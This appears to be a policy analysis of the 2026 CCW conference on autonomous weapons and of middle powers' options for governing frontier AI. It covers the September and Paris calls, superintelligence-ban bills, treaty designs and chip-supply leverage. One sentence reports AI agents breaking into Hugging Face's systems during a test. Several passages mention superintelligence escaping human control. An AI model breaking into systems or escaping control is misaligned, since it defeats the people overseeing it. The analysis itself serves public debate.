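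In October the seven sponsors, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the group negotiate a new CCW protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. The negotiators would have worked from the report that the United States and Russia had already accepted, and the sponsors did not ask the conference to approve any particular prohibition.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee that would draft the mandate, suggested 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. His plan allowed five more days but finished a year later. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed the 2028 date early in the conference, while about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

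NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons. Both had opposed binding rules at the previous review conference in December 2021. Amnesty International said then that a powerful minority was blocking the majority, and The National's *UN talks fail to reach agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported that states had agreed "merely to continue discussions".

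### How the wording changed overnight

A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference's first day, Monday 16 November (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia had used a similar objection to hold up an expert meeting in March 2022.

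Løvold gives the fullest account of the last two days. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he sympathizes with the majority, but NPR and ABC News describe the same outcome.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main terms are in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
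| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly set out existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions is gone |
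| 4:30 | Delegates come out and announce the compromise |

By two in the morning, the majority had already dropped its demand for a protocol, so there was no longer a treaty mandate for Russia to block. Russia still rejected the proposed verb and any mention of prohibitions.

Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. By Putnam's reasoning, such a claim is not very convincing from a government that faces as few domestic constraints as Russia's. Whether anyone believed it mattered little, because Russia would have been content with no mandate at all, and the other delegates could not make Moscow change its instructions in the few hours left.

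The final bargaining also took place behind closed doors. Stigma works best when a government has to defend its objection in public, and a delegate who rejects a word in a private drafting session faces very little of that pressure. In October the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, had published a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents wanted one, with similar results in France and Germany, but none of those countries was leading the opposition.

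### What the majority gained over the 2023 mandate

| Year | What the CCW's members asked the experts to do | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Existing protocols were one example to consider |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Undecided until the drafting ends |

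A United Nations document (2025) reproduces the 2023 wording. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech by the Dutch disarmament ambassador, calls this wording "a carefully crafted formula". It also allowed the experts to recommend "other possible measures" and required them to report by the end of 2026.

The majority's clearest gain is a change in the experts' task. They spent three years on the elements of an agreement, and in 2027 and 2028 they are to write the agreement itself. The deadline was not a gain, because the 2023 mandate also had one. All three mandates include the phrase "by consensus", so any member can still stop the work.

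Losing the verb "negotiate" may matter less to the majority than the hours spent on it suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the convention. Russia sponsored the 2019 resolution, so it knows that a mandate to "elaborate" can produce a treaty. But that resolution named a convention as the goal. The Geneva text refers only to an "instrument", which could turn out to be a set of guidelines, so losing the word "protocol" was a bigger setback for the majority than losing "negotiate".

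The seven sponsors wanted a binding text in one year, and the United States wanted a voluntary one in five. The conference agreed on two years and left the legal form open. The majority got Schialer's timetable, and the one-year proposal may have helped by making two years look moderate. But leaving the form open favours the objectors, because under a consensus rule a text stays voluntary unless the conference agrees to make it binding. Compared with the US offer, the majority gained a deadline three years earlier and kept a chance of a protocol.

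Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reported, and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the outcome but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

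### The summits that asked for less

If the majority failed because it asked for a binding treaty, states that asked for a voluntary text should have done better. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action with no prohibitions or binding duties. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint".

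The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, and both the United States and China declined. The document's requests were modest. It listed 20 principles, affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI, encouraged clear chains of command, and invited governments to share information about their oversight where national security allowed.

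The Netherlands and South Korea had already taken the approach that critics of ban-first demands recommend. They asked for voluntary principles, invited the major military powers and built up the text gradually, but they lost American support at about the same time as the treaty campaign did. The United States had endorsed the first two summit texts and voted for Austria's first two resolutions. It rejected the summit text and the resolutions after the change of administration. This suggests that American politics mattered more than how much either group asked for. China's refusal in Seoul came earlier and needs a separate explanation.

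The CCW adopted eleven voluntary principles by consensus in 2019, and in 2023 the modest approach got the United States and China to sign the same text, which the treaty campaign has not done. Supporters of small steps can fairly argue that the majority might have won more texts like these if it had not insisted on binding law. But neither the principles nor the summits visibly changed the weapons that the United States, China or Russia were building.

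The most specific limit on military AI that Washington and Beijing have accepted came from outside both processes. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side feared the other's mistakes on this subject, and no coalition of middle powers took part in the meeting.

### Whose conduct changed, and who lost access

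The campaign for a treaty has not visibly changed the conduct of the large military powers either. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", dates from 2012, before Pakistan's call for a ban. The use of such weapons in war seems to be increasing. According to ABC News, activists say drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, although not widely. NPR reported that semi-autonomous drones, with a person still in control, were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

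These wars make it harder to persuade armies that they can do without the technology. In Ukraine both sides jam each other's radio links, so a drone that can finish its attack without a signal is much more useful than one that cannot. Unlike landmines in the 1990s, autonomous weapons are gaining military value while the talks go on.

Most of the treaty's seven sponsors had little to give up. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama were not preparing to build autonomous weapons on any scale, and none of the seven has had to cancel a major programme because of its own proposal. Members could have more to give up if a treaty took effect. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even make. Most members of an autonomous weapons treaty would be giving up something they could afford, whereas almost every member of the nuclear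 ban had already given up nuclear weapons.

States that asked for a treaty have kept their place in the talks. Brazil, which joined Austria and Chile in proposing treaty negotiations in 2018, chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. The Netherlands, a supporter of the two-tier approach, chaired it for the next three years, and a Peruvian drafted the proposed mandate. At a meeting in September, the chair of the preparatory talks thanked the Dutch chairman for reaching consensus on the elements of an instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Both moderate and ambitious states have had access to the drafting, but under a consensus rule neither the chairs nor the majority could overcome an objection from Russia.

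### Too much asked, too much conceded, or the wrong forum

It is hard to argue that the majority asked for too much in November 2026. It had dropped its demand for a total ban years earlier, and the seven sponsors proposed negotiations without naming any weapon to prohibit. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" after the majority had stopped insisting on a treaty. The United States did take a consistent position, proposing a voluntary code of conduct in 2021 and wanting voluntary guidelines in 2026. It opposed any binding rule, so a more modest one would not have helped.

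Critics of the majority's tactics have a stronger case that it conceded too much. Stop Killer Robots had advised governments before the conference that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but governments accepted such a mandate anyway. The majority gave up the protocol and then the prohibitions on Friday night and early Saturday, and in Løvold's account Russia and the United States gave up nothing comparable in return. Some states also gave warnings they did not act on. Belgium had said in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and Pakistan said on the second day that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Russia now has good reason to discount similar warnings in 2028.

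But a refusal would probably not have moved Russia. If the conference had ended without a mandate, the expert group would have stopped meeting, and Russia and the United States would have kept developing their weapons. Most of the states that rejected the weak CCW protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 already had their own treaty, but the majority in Geneva would have had no talks at all, at least until governments could organise some elsewhere. Some negotiators defended the deal to NPR as "better than nothing".

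The consensus rule best explains the wording. Under the General Assembly's rules, which allow decisions by vote, the states that backed Schialer's plan would have had a treaty mandate by Wednesday. But the choice of forum does not explain everything, because a vote would not have made Russia or the United States obey the result. It also does not explain why the majority stayed in the CCW after the failure of 2021. Governments stayed because they wanted the major military powers in any treaty, which meant those powers could decide what the treaty talks were called.

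### Whether to leave the CCW

The case for leaving the CCW is that its last protocol dates from 2003, and its experts have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade without producing a new one. Canada and Norway left the same forum to write the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Løvold argues that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to act elsewhere. The General Assembly is the obvious place, since it already has a yearly resolution on the subject with more than 150 supporters and held consultations in New York in May 2025.

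Waiting is also unlikely to bring a friendlier American government into the talks. The experts' mandate ends in 2028, and the next American president takes office in January 2029. Unless the conference extends the deadline, the administration that proposed five years of voluntary guidelines will still be in power when the CCW decides whether its text should be binding.

The United Nations and the ICRC argued for the CCW in August 2026. In a joint appeal, reported in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, they said the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules. After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty. The CCW's advantage is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A treaty without them would leave out the main producers and several of the main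 users.

Moving the talks to the General Assembly might also break up the coalition that the two-tier approach created. France, Germany and the other Europeans who joined in 2022 want a treaty, but they also want weapons that can deter Russia, and they may not accept rules that bind them but not Russia. Five of their neighbours have just left the landmine treaty for that reason. In the General Assembly, the most ambitious states could win votes on the text, as they did on the nuclear ban, which could make it harder for American allies to join.

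Autonomous weapons are also harder to define and inspect than landmines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update can turn a drone that needs a human operator into one that does not. States writing a treaty without the main producers would have to define human control with less access to the people who build the systems. However, another conference could start from the experts' draft, which already contains elements that the United States and Russia accepted in September.

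Governments can attend the CCW sessions in 2027 while they prepare a General Assembly resolution to open treaty negotiations. The resolution would give the majority the alternative it lacked on the last night in Geneva. It would affect Russia and the United States only if they preferred a weak CCW text to a stronger treaty they had no part in writing, and neither has shown that preference. It might have more effect on France and Germany, which would have to say whether they would negotiate without Russia and the United States.

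## What governments ask for on frontier AI, and what they could withhold

Governments first demanded a ban on autonomous weapons, then reduced the demand to win support. Their opening demands on frontier AI have been much weaker. By early December 2026, no national government appears to have called for a pause or ban on the most capable models or on superintelligence. Campaigners, scientists and some legislators have, but none of those legislators has their government's backing.

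### The September Call

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders about AI after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of development. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

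On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want AI to remain under human direction and control. They say companies should be required to test models before release and should give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

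News reports from that week describe a single document in ways that can suggest two, a declaration on human control by 22 countries and a call by 21. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Two signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

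None of the signatories asked anyone to stop building AI. The closest the text comes to a pause is the idea of convening states when a threshold is crossed, since a government could propose a halt at such a meeting. But the leaders named no threshold and promised nothing beyond the meeting. Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which all belong to the nuclear ban treaty, signed this much milder text.

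The leaders were also mostly addressing companies based outside their own countries. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and nearly all the leading developers are in the first four.

President Trump answered the next day at the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said his Justice Department would watch the technology instead. Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that Trump likened warnings about AI to earlier warnings about climate change. He also announced that his government would rename the technology "super intelligence", which RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) quotes him calling "much more accurate". Compulsory testing was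 already a fairly small request, and because he refused international control of any kind, his speech can't be used to judge whether a smaller request would have done better than a larger one.

Some people in the industry had asked for more than the governments did. Several American AI leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua. The day after Trump spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer during an OpenAI test.

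### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's deadline

France, which had not signed the September text, launched its own on 9 November. The signatories begin by affirming their "shared interest and common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence", which is far from a demand for a ban (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026; Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

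Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to accept outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris text made testing optional, whereas the leaders' September text, which no company signed, had asked for compulsory testing. Canada signed both texts, so its government evidently saw no conflict between them.

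The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has come closest to asking for a change in the pace of AI development. In September he wanted states to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI, and on 23 November he asked them to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, before the deadline, so his successor will have to press for it. The UN has some existing work to build on. Its scientific panel on AI warned in June that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, and governments held the first UN dialogue on governing AI in Geneva in July.

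Campaigners welcomed all this and asked for more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, urged each country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He also wanted countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's reply to the September Call, also called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. A national government could adopt most of these measures without a treaty.

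### Lawmakers who want a ban

The most developed proposal from inside a middle power is a British bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

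A ban might come too late if it applied only once a system was shown to meet this definition, so the draft also covers the steps towards building one. Ministers would have to track who uses large amounts of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies on its own. Automating AI research would be a crime, whatever the result. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would order the trained model to be destroyed.

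This would immediately apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would not apply to Google in California, and the drafters acknowledge this limit by listing progress towards an international ban among the Act's purposes.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, though binding rules are not the same as a ban.

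The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. Without government time, a bill like Sobel's waits behind other private members' bills, and if MPs do not reach it by mid-afternoon, a single shouted objection is enough to postpone it. Very few such bills become law.

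Burnham has still said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement as G20 chair. On 12 November, the day before that second reading was due, the Cabinet Office published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers computing power and defence as well as AI security and international governance. The list helps explain why governments like these have not asked for a ban, since they want more AI as well as safer AI.

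In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The ban would be permanent (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Violators could face 20 years in prison, which Global News compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). Wu (*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026) presents the bill as a cause of the Democratic Party's left. The president has already rejected much weaker measures. But an American law would bind most of the major AI companies, which no British or Canadian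 law can do.

Politicians seem to find it easier to ask for limits on AI after leaving office. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in 2025 to seek international bans on unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI. It lists 11 former heads of state and ministers among its supporters.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Two groups have worked out in some detail what an international ban might look like. They disagree about who has to go first.

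The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. Aaron Scher and his colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would limit their own AI development. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not make more capable ones until it was safe to do so.

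The treaty would work mainly by controlling chips, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them and only a few factories can make them. Governments would first locate their AI chips and move any cluster of more than about 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would then prohibit training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10²². GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the proposed limit, so the treaty would have capped training well below what companies were already doing when MIRI wrote it.

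A limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is more than GPT-4 used. Scher and his colleagues would therefore also prohibit research into more efficient training and other work towards superintelligence.

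Checking for restricted research is much harder than counting chips. A research idea may need only a few people and a small cluster, and a state that suspected a rival of pursuing one would have to rely on spies, interviews and whistleblowers. The treaty's designers admit that progress in AI could make it less effective, and that governments lack the political will for it. The treaty would allow sanctions against outsiders who build large clusters anyway and, as a last resort, sabotage or force.

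Middle powers could host inspectors, report chip sales and help pay for the system, but they could not start it, because it depends on the two governments with the most reason to race each other. One of them has just told the United Nations that it rejects international control.

### A ban that starts without the superpowers

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and three colleagues proposed a plan meant to remove that dependence. A group of middle powers would prohibit dangerous AI development at home, agree to inspect one another, and use trade to push all other countries towards the same rules. Co-author Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, the group behind Sobel's bill.

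The agreement would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population, so no government would bear the burden alone. Members would then restrict trade with states that stayed outside, and tighten the restrictions as membership grew. Those states would lose more trade with each new member, until even the United States and China would prefer to join, or at least to stop.

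The closest thing to such a coalition is the group of 20 countries behind the September Call. They produce about 15 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates but have only about 6 per cent of its people. If the rest of the European Union joined, their share of output would rise to about 25 per cent, past the threshold, but their share of population would still be below 10 per cent. To reach 20 per cent of the world's population, they would need India, or Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. The population test therefore matters more than the wealth test. It would give the agreement a better claim to speak for the world, but it would give a great deal of influence to India, which did not sign the far weaker Call and has a long record of refusing treaties it regards as unequal. A treaty this demanding would also attract fewer members than the Call did, because of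 the trade-off between depth and membership.

Trade gives middle powers little leverage over the United States, which sells most of what it makes at home. In 2024 the EU and Canada together bought American goods and services worth roughly 4 per cent of US GDP. Losing those sales would be serious, but Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth close to a fifth of its own GDP, so a trade war would hurt Canada far more. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and Ottawa withdrew the tax two days later. A coalition would be harder to bully than a single country, as long as no member accepted a separate deal.

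The plan also makes the large assumption that lost trade can outweigh whatever a government expects to gain from superintelligence. Losing 4 per cent of GDP will not stop American or Chinese leaders if they think whoever wins the race to build it will dominate the world, and leaders who share the coalition's fear that nobody could control such a system hardly need sanctions to persuade them. The restrictions would matter mostly to a government that was undecided or whose business leaders and legislators were already divided.

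Speed is perhaps the proposal's weakest point. Governments would have to negotiate the agreement, get it through their parliaments, recruit countries with a fifth of the world's population and then wait for economic pressure to work. Supporters can reply that the early steps have value even if the later ones fail, because a group of states with inspectors and a shared definition of dangerous AI would be ready if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing.

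### Strategies that avoid a ban

Other analysts think middle powers should assume they cannot stop the rise of frontier AI and should look for the best position within it.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, emphasise adoption, an approach in which a country gains most by getting AI into its firms, hospitals and government offices quickly, whoever built the model. The country avoids the huge cost of training a rival system and doesn't have to quarrel with the supplier, but it becomes dependent. Once its hospitals run on an American model, its government can no longer plausibly threaten to do without it, so its fallback gets worse as the strategy succeeds. Keeping several suppliers, or systems that can run on models anyone can download, would reduce the problem, though quality would suffer somewhat.

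Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has proposed that middle powers bargain by offering the United States support. That support might include providing power and land for data centres, keeping chip-making equipment out of China, or giving diplomatic backing. In return, a government could ask for reliable access to frontier AI, a share of the income or a say over safety. This is much closer to what Odell calls integrative bargaining than demanding a ban is, because Washington would get something it wants.

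The deal would be hard to enforce afterwards. A government's support is worth most while the United States thinks it might lose to China, but the promised shares would come later, when the United States might not need anyone. A government that accepted such a promise would be trusting a much stronger partner to keep it. It would do better to take part of what it is promised at once, in chips or in seats on whatever body approves new models, and to keep something it could still withhold.

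Chatham House, the London think tank, favours countries specialising in a part of the AI industry where they can be hard to replace, instead of trying to copy the whole industry. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a more ambitious plan at the UN General Assembly, where he said nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers. He wants a group of countries to pool money and computing power to build a shared open-source frontier model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날*). This would directly improve the members' fallback if negotiations fail, but it would also add another developer to the race.

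These disagreements come from different judgements about the technology. If a superintelligence would probably escape human control, as Amadori and Scher believe, then a share of the income from one is worthless and adopting earlier AI systems faster is a distraction. If companies can control such systems, or cannot build them for decades, then a government that fights a trade war for a ban will have suffered heavy losses for nothing. Specialisation is the strategy most compatible with both views, because a state that makes something indispensable can use it to bargain for access or to enforce a prohibition, and can decide which later.

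### What they hold, and for how long

| Asset | Main holders outside the United States and China | Signed the September Call by 22 September? | How soon others could manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands, with German optics and lasers | Both | Many years |
| Advanced processor manufacturing | Taiwan | No | Several years; factories in Arizona have started production |
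| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | No | Two to four years |
| Chip chemicals, wafers and coating machines | Japan | No | Months for some chemicals, years for others |
| Customers and market access | European Union, India, Britain, Canada | The Commission, some EU members and Canada | Immediately, at the cost of lost sales |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, Gulf states | Canada, Norway, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates | One to three years |
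| Researchers and safety testers | Britain, Canada, France, India | Canada only | Months, if people move |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. No other asset on the list would take rivals as long to replace. Developing the technology took about two decades. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028.

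Dutch leverage from EUV machines is also harder to use than it looks. ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the Dutch in return. Washington used that leverage to keep EUV machines out of China, so an embargo now would change nothing for China, which has never been able to buy them. It would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, two other potential members of a middle-power coalition, and would affect American AI companies only through them.

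Refusing to sell new chipmaking machines would also take effect slowly. Suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubled from 50 units to 100 in the past year, and would otherwise double again to 200 and then 400. If factories got no new machines and kept adding 50 units a year, the total would still grow to 150 and then 200. After two years companies would have half of what they expected, but twice what they have today. The real gap would be smaller, because factories can make more AI chips on their existing machines, for instance by making fewer phone chips. Refusing to service machines already in use would have a quicker effect.

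South Korea could act faster. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that feed them data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of it in 2025. If deliveries stopped, the stock in the example would stay near 100 once firms had used up their reserves. Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest and would need several years to build enough factories to fill the gap. But South Korea relies on American troops to help defend it against nuclear-armed North Korea, and its government did not join even the September Call.

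Withholding supplies also pushes customers to find other suppliers. In July 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. Korean firms found domestic sources of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, within months, bought some light-sensitive coatings through Belgium, and kept their factories running. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but its exporters never fully recovered the business they had lost. A threat to cut off supplies probably gives a country more leverage before it is carried out, and it gives even more when buyers have no other supplier, as with EUV machines.

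Market access is easier to withdraw and restore. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with age checks and clearer privacy information. These changes were minor for OpenAI, and Italy was not asking it to stop training models. The EU, with some 450 million people, could ask for more, and it could already fine AI companies a share of their worldwide turnover. Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets would also put pressure on companies through their sales, without restricting chips. A firm that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept the lost sales, though they would concern its investors.

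Energy gives middle powers less leverage than the size of data centres suggests, because a company refused a site in Norway can build in Texas. Canada supplies more than a quarter of the uranium that American power companies buy, but those companies keep large stocks. The Gulf states have cheap power and money to invest, but they need American permission to import AI chips.

Of the things governments could withhold, they have least control over people. Britain and Canada trained many of the field's leading researchers, who can move to California in a few weeks if their own country prohibits their work. A ban like Sobel's would show how many would leave. But Britain also has a team of testers in its AI Security Institute, and leading companies already give the institute models before release. Britain could offer or withhold the testers' assessments. Withholding them would matter more if other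 governments refused to admit models the institute had not examined.

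## What the record predicts for calls to pause or ban frontier AI

No government appears to have opened talks on AI by demanding a ban, so any prediction has to rest on what happened when governments demanded bans on weapons.

| Talks | What the possessors needed from the sponsors | What the demand added to the text | Whose conduct changed | Sponsors' access and standing | How states that asked for less fared |
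|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1965–68 | Many signatures, though not India's | Nothing that India asked for, but its demand made regular reviews easier to accept | Non-nuclear members gave up the bomb; the possessors changed little | India stayed outside and lost its influence on the text | Mexico and Sweden got their wording into the treaty |
| CTBT, 1994–96 | Signatures from every state able to test, including India | A ban on every explosion, but no deadline for disarmament | Nearly all testing stopped | India faced sanctions, then won nuclear trade, mostly for other reasons | Australia wrote the central rule |
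| TPNW, 2017 | Nothing | Almost everything the sponsors wanted | Hardly anyone's | The possessors stopped attending; standing elsewhere held or rose | Umbrella states won almost no reductions |
| Autonomous weapons, 2013–26 | Nothing | A task to "elaborate" an instrument of unknown legal form | No visible change | Sponsors kept chairs and drafting roles | The summits won voluntary texts, then lost American support |

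The possessors made real concessions in the two sets of talks where they wanted other states to join, and almost none in the other two. That fits the idea that a demand works when the great powers need the sponsor's signature, but India's experience in the test-ban talks shows that this isn't always enough. Russia, China and Britain wanted India bound so much that they wrote a rule giving it a veto, yet its demand for a disarmament deadline still failed. To get a signature they need, possessors seem to make only concessions that matter less to them than the signature does.

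Cooperation between the great powers explains the table about as well. Washington and Moscow were cooperating on the treaty in 1968 and 1996 and were at odds in 2017 and 2026. Great powers that are working together may be more willing to make concessions of any kind, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

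These four talks support only a narrow claim. No possessor gave up a weapon because states whose cooperation it did not need had demanded a ban, and those states did not get any disarmament by asking for less either.

### Differences that make a ban easier to demand

Nuclear weapons may make controlling a technology look easier than it usually is. The magazine Asterisk notes that almost every other invention of the 1940s, including the jet engine and the electronic computer, has spread around the world, while only nine countries have the bomb. Still, some features of AI make demanding a ban first more promising than it was for nuclear weapons.

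*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, contrasts its aim with that of the NPT, which is to contain a threat that already exists. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, no army has built its plans around it and no government would have to dismantle it. The nearest precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had come to depend on such weapons.

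But nobody has seen the harm either, and several works in Hatz's review note that governments share no view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to prevent a nuclear catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb, partly by urging colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace's study of his efforts, which Hatz summarises, found limited or ambiguous success at best. The advantage is also smaller for a pause on frontier AI, because frontier models already exist and people pay for them.

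AI's supply chain runs through middle powers, which is the largest difference in their favour today. The sponsors of the nuclear ban made nothing that a warhead factory needed to buy, whereas AI developers depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could make a ban effective even if some countries stayed out. The argument is most convincing if the coalition includes the United States, where the largest cloud companies are. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see limits in the comparison with uranium, because chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect and controlling hardware matters much less once someone has released a trained model. So far, none of the states with the strongest position in the supply chain has asked for a ban.

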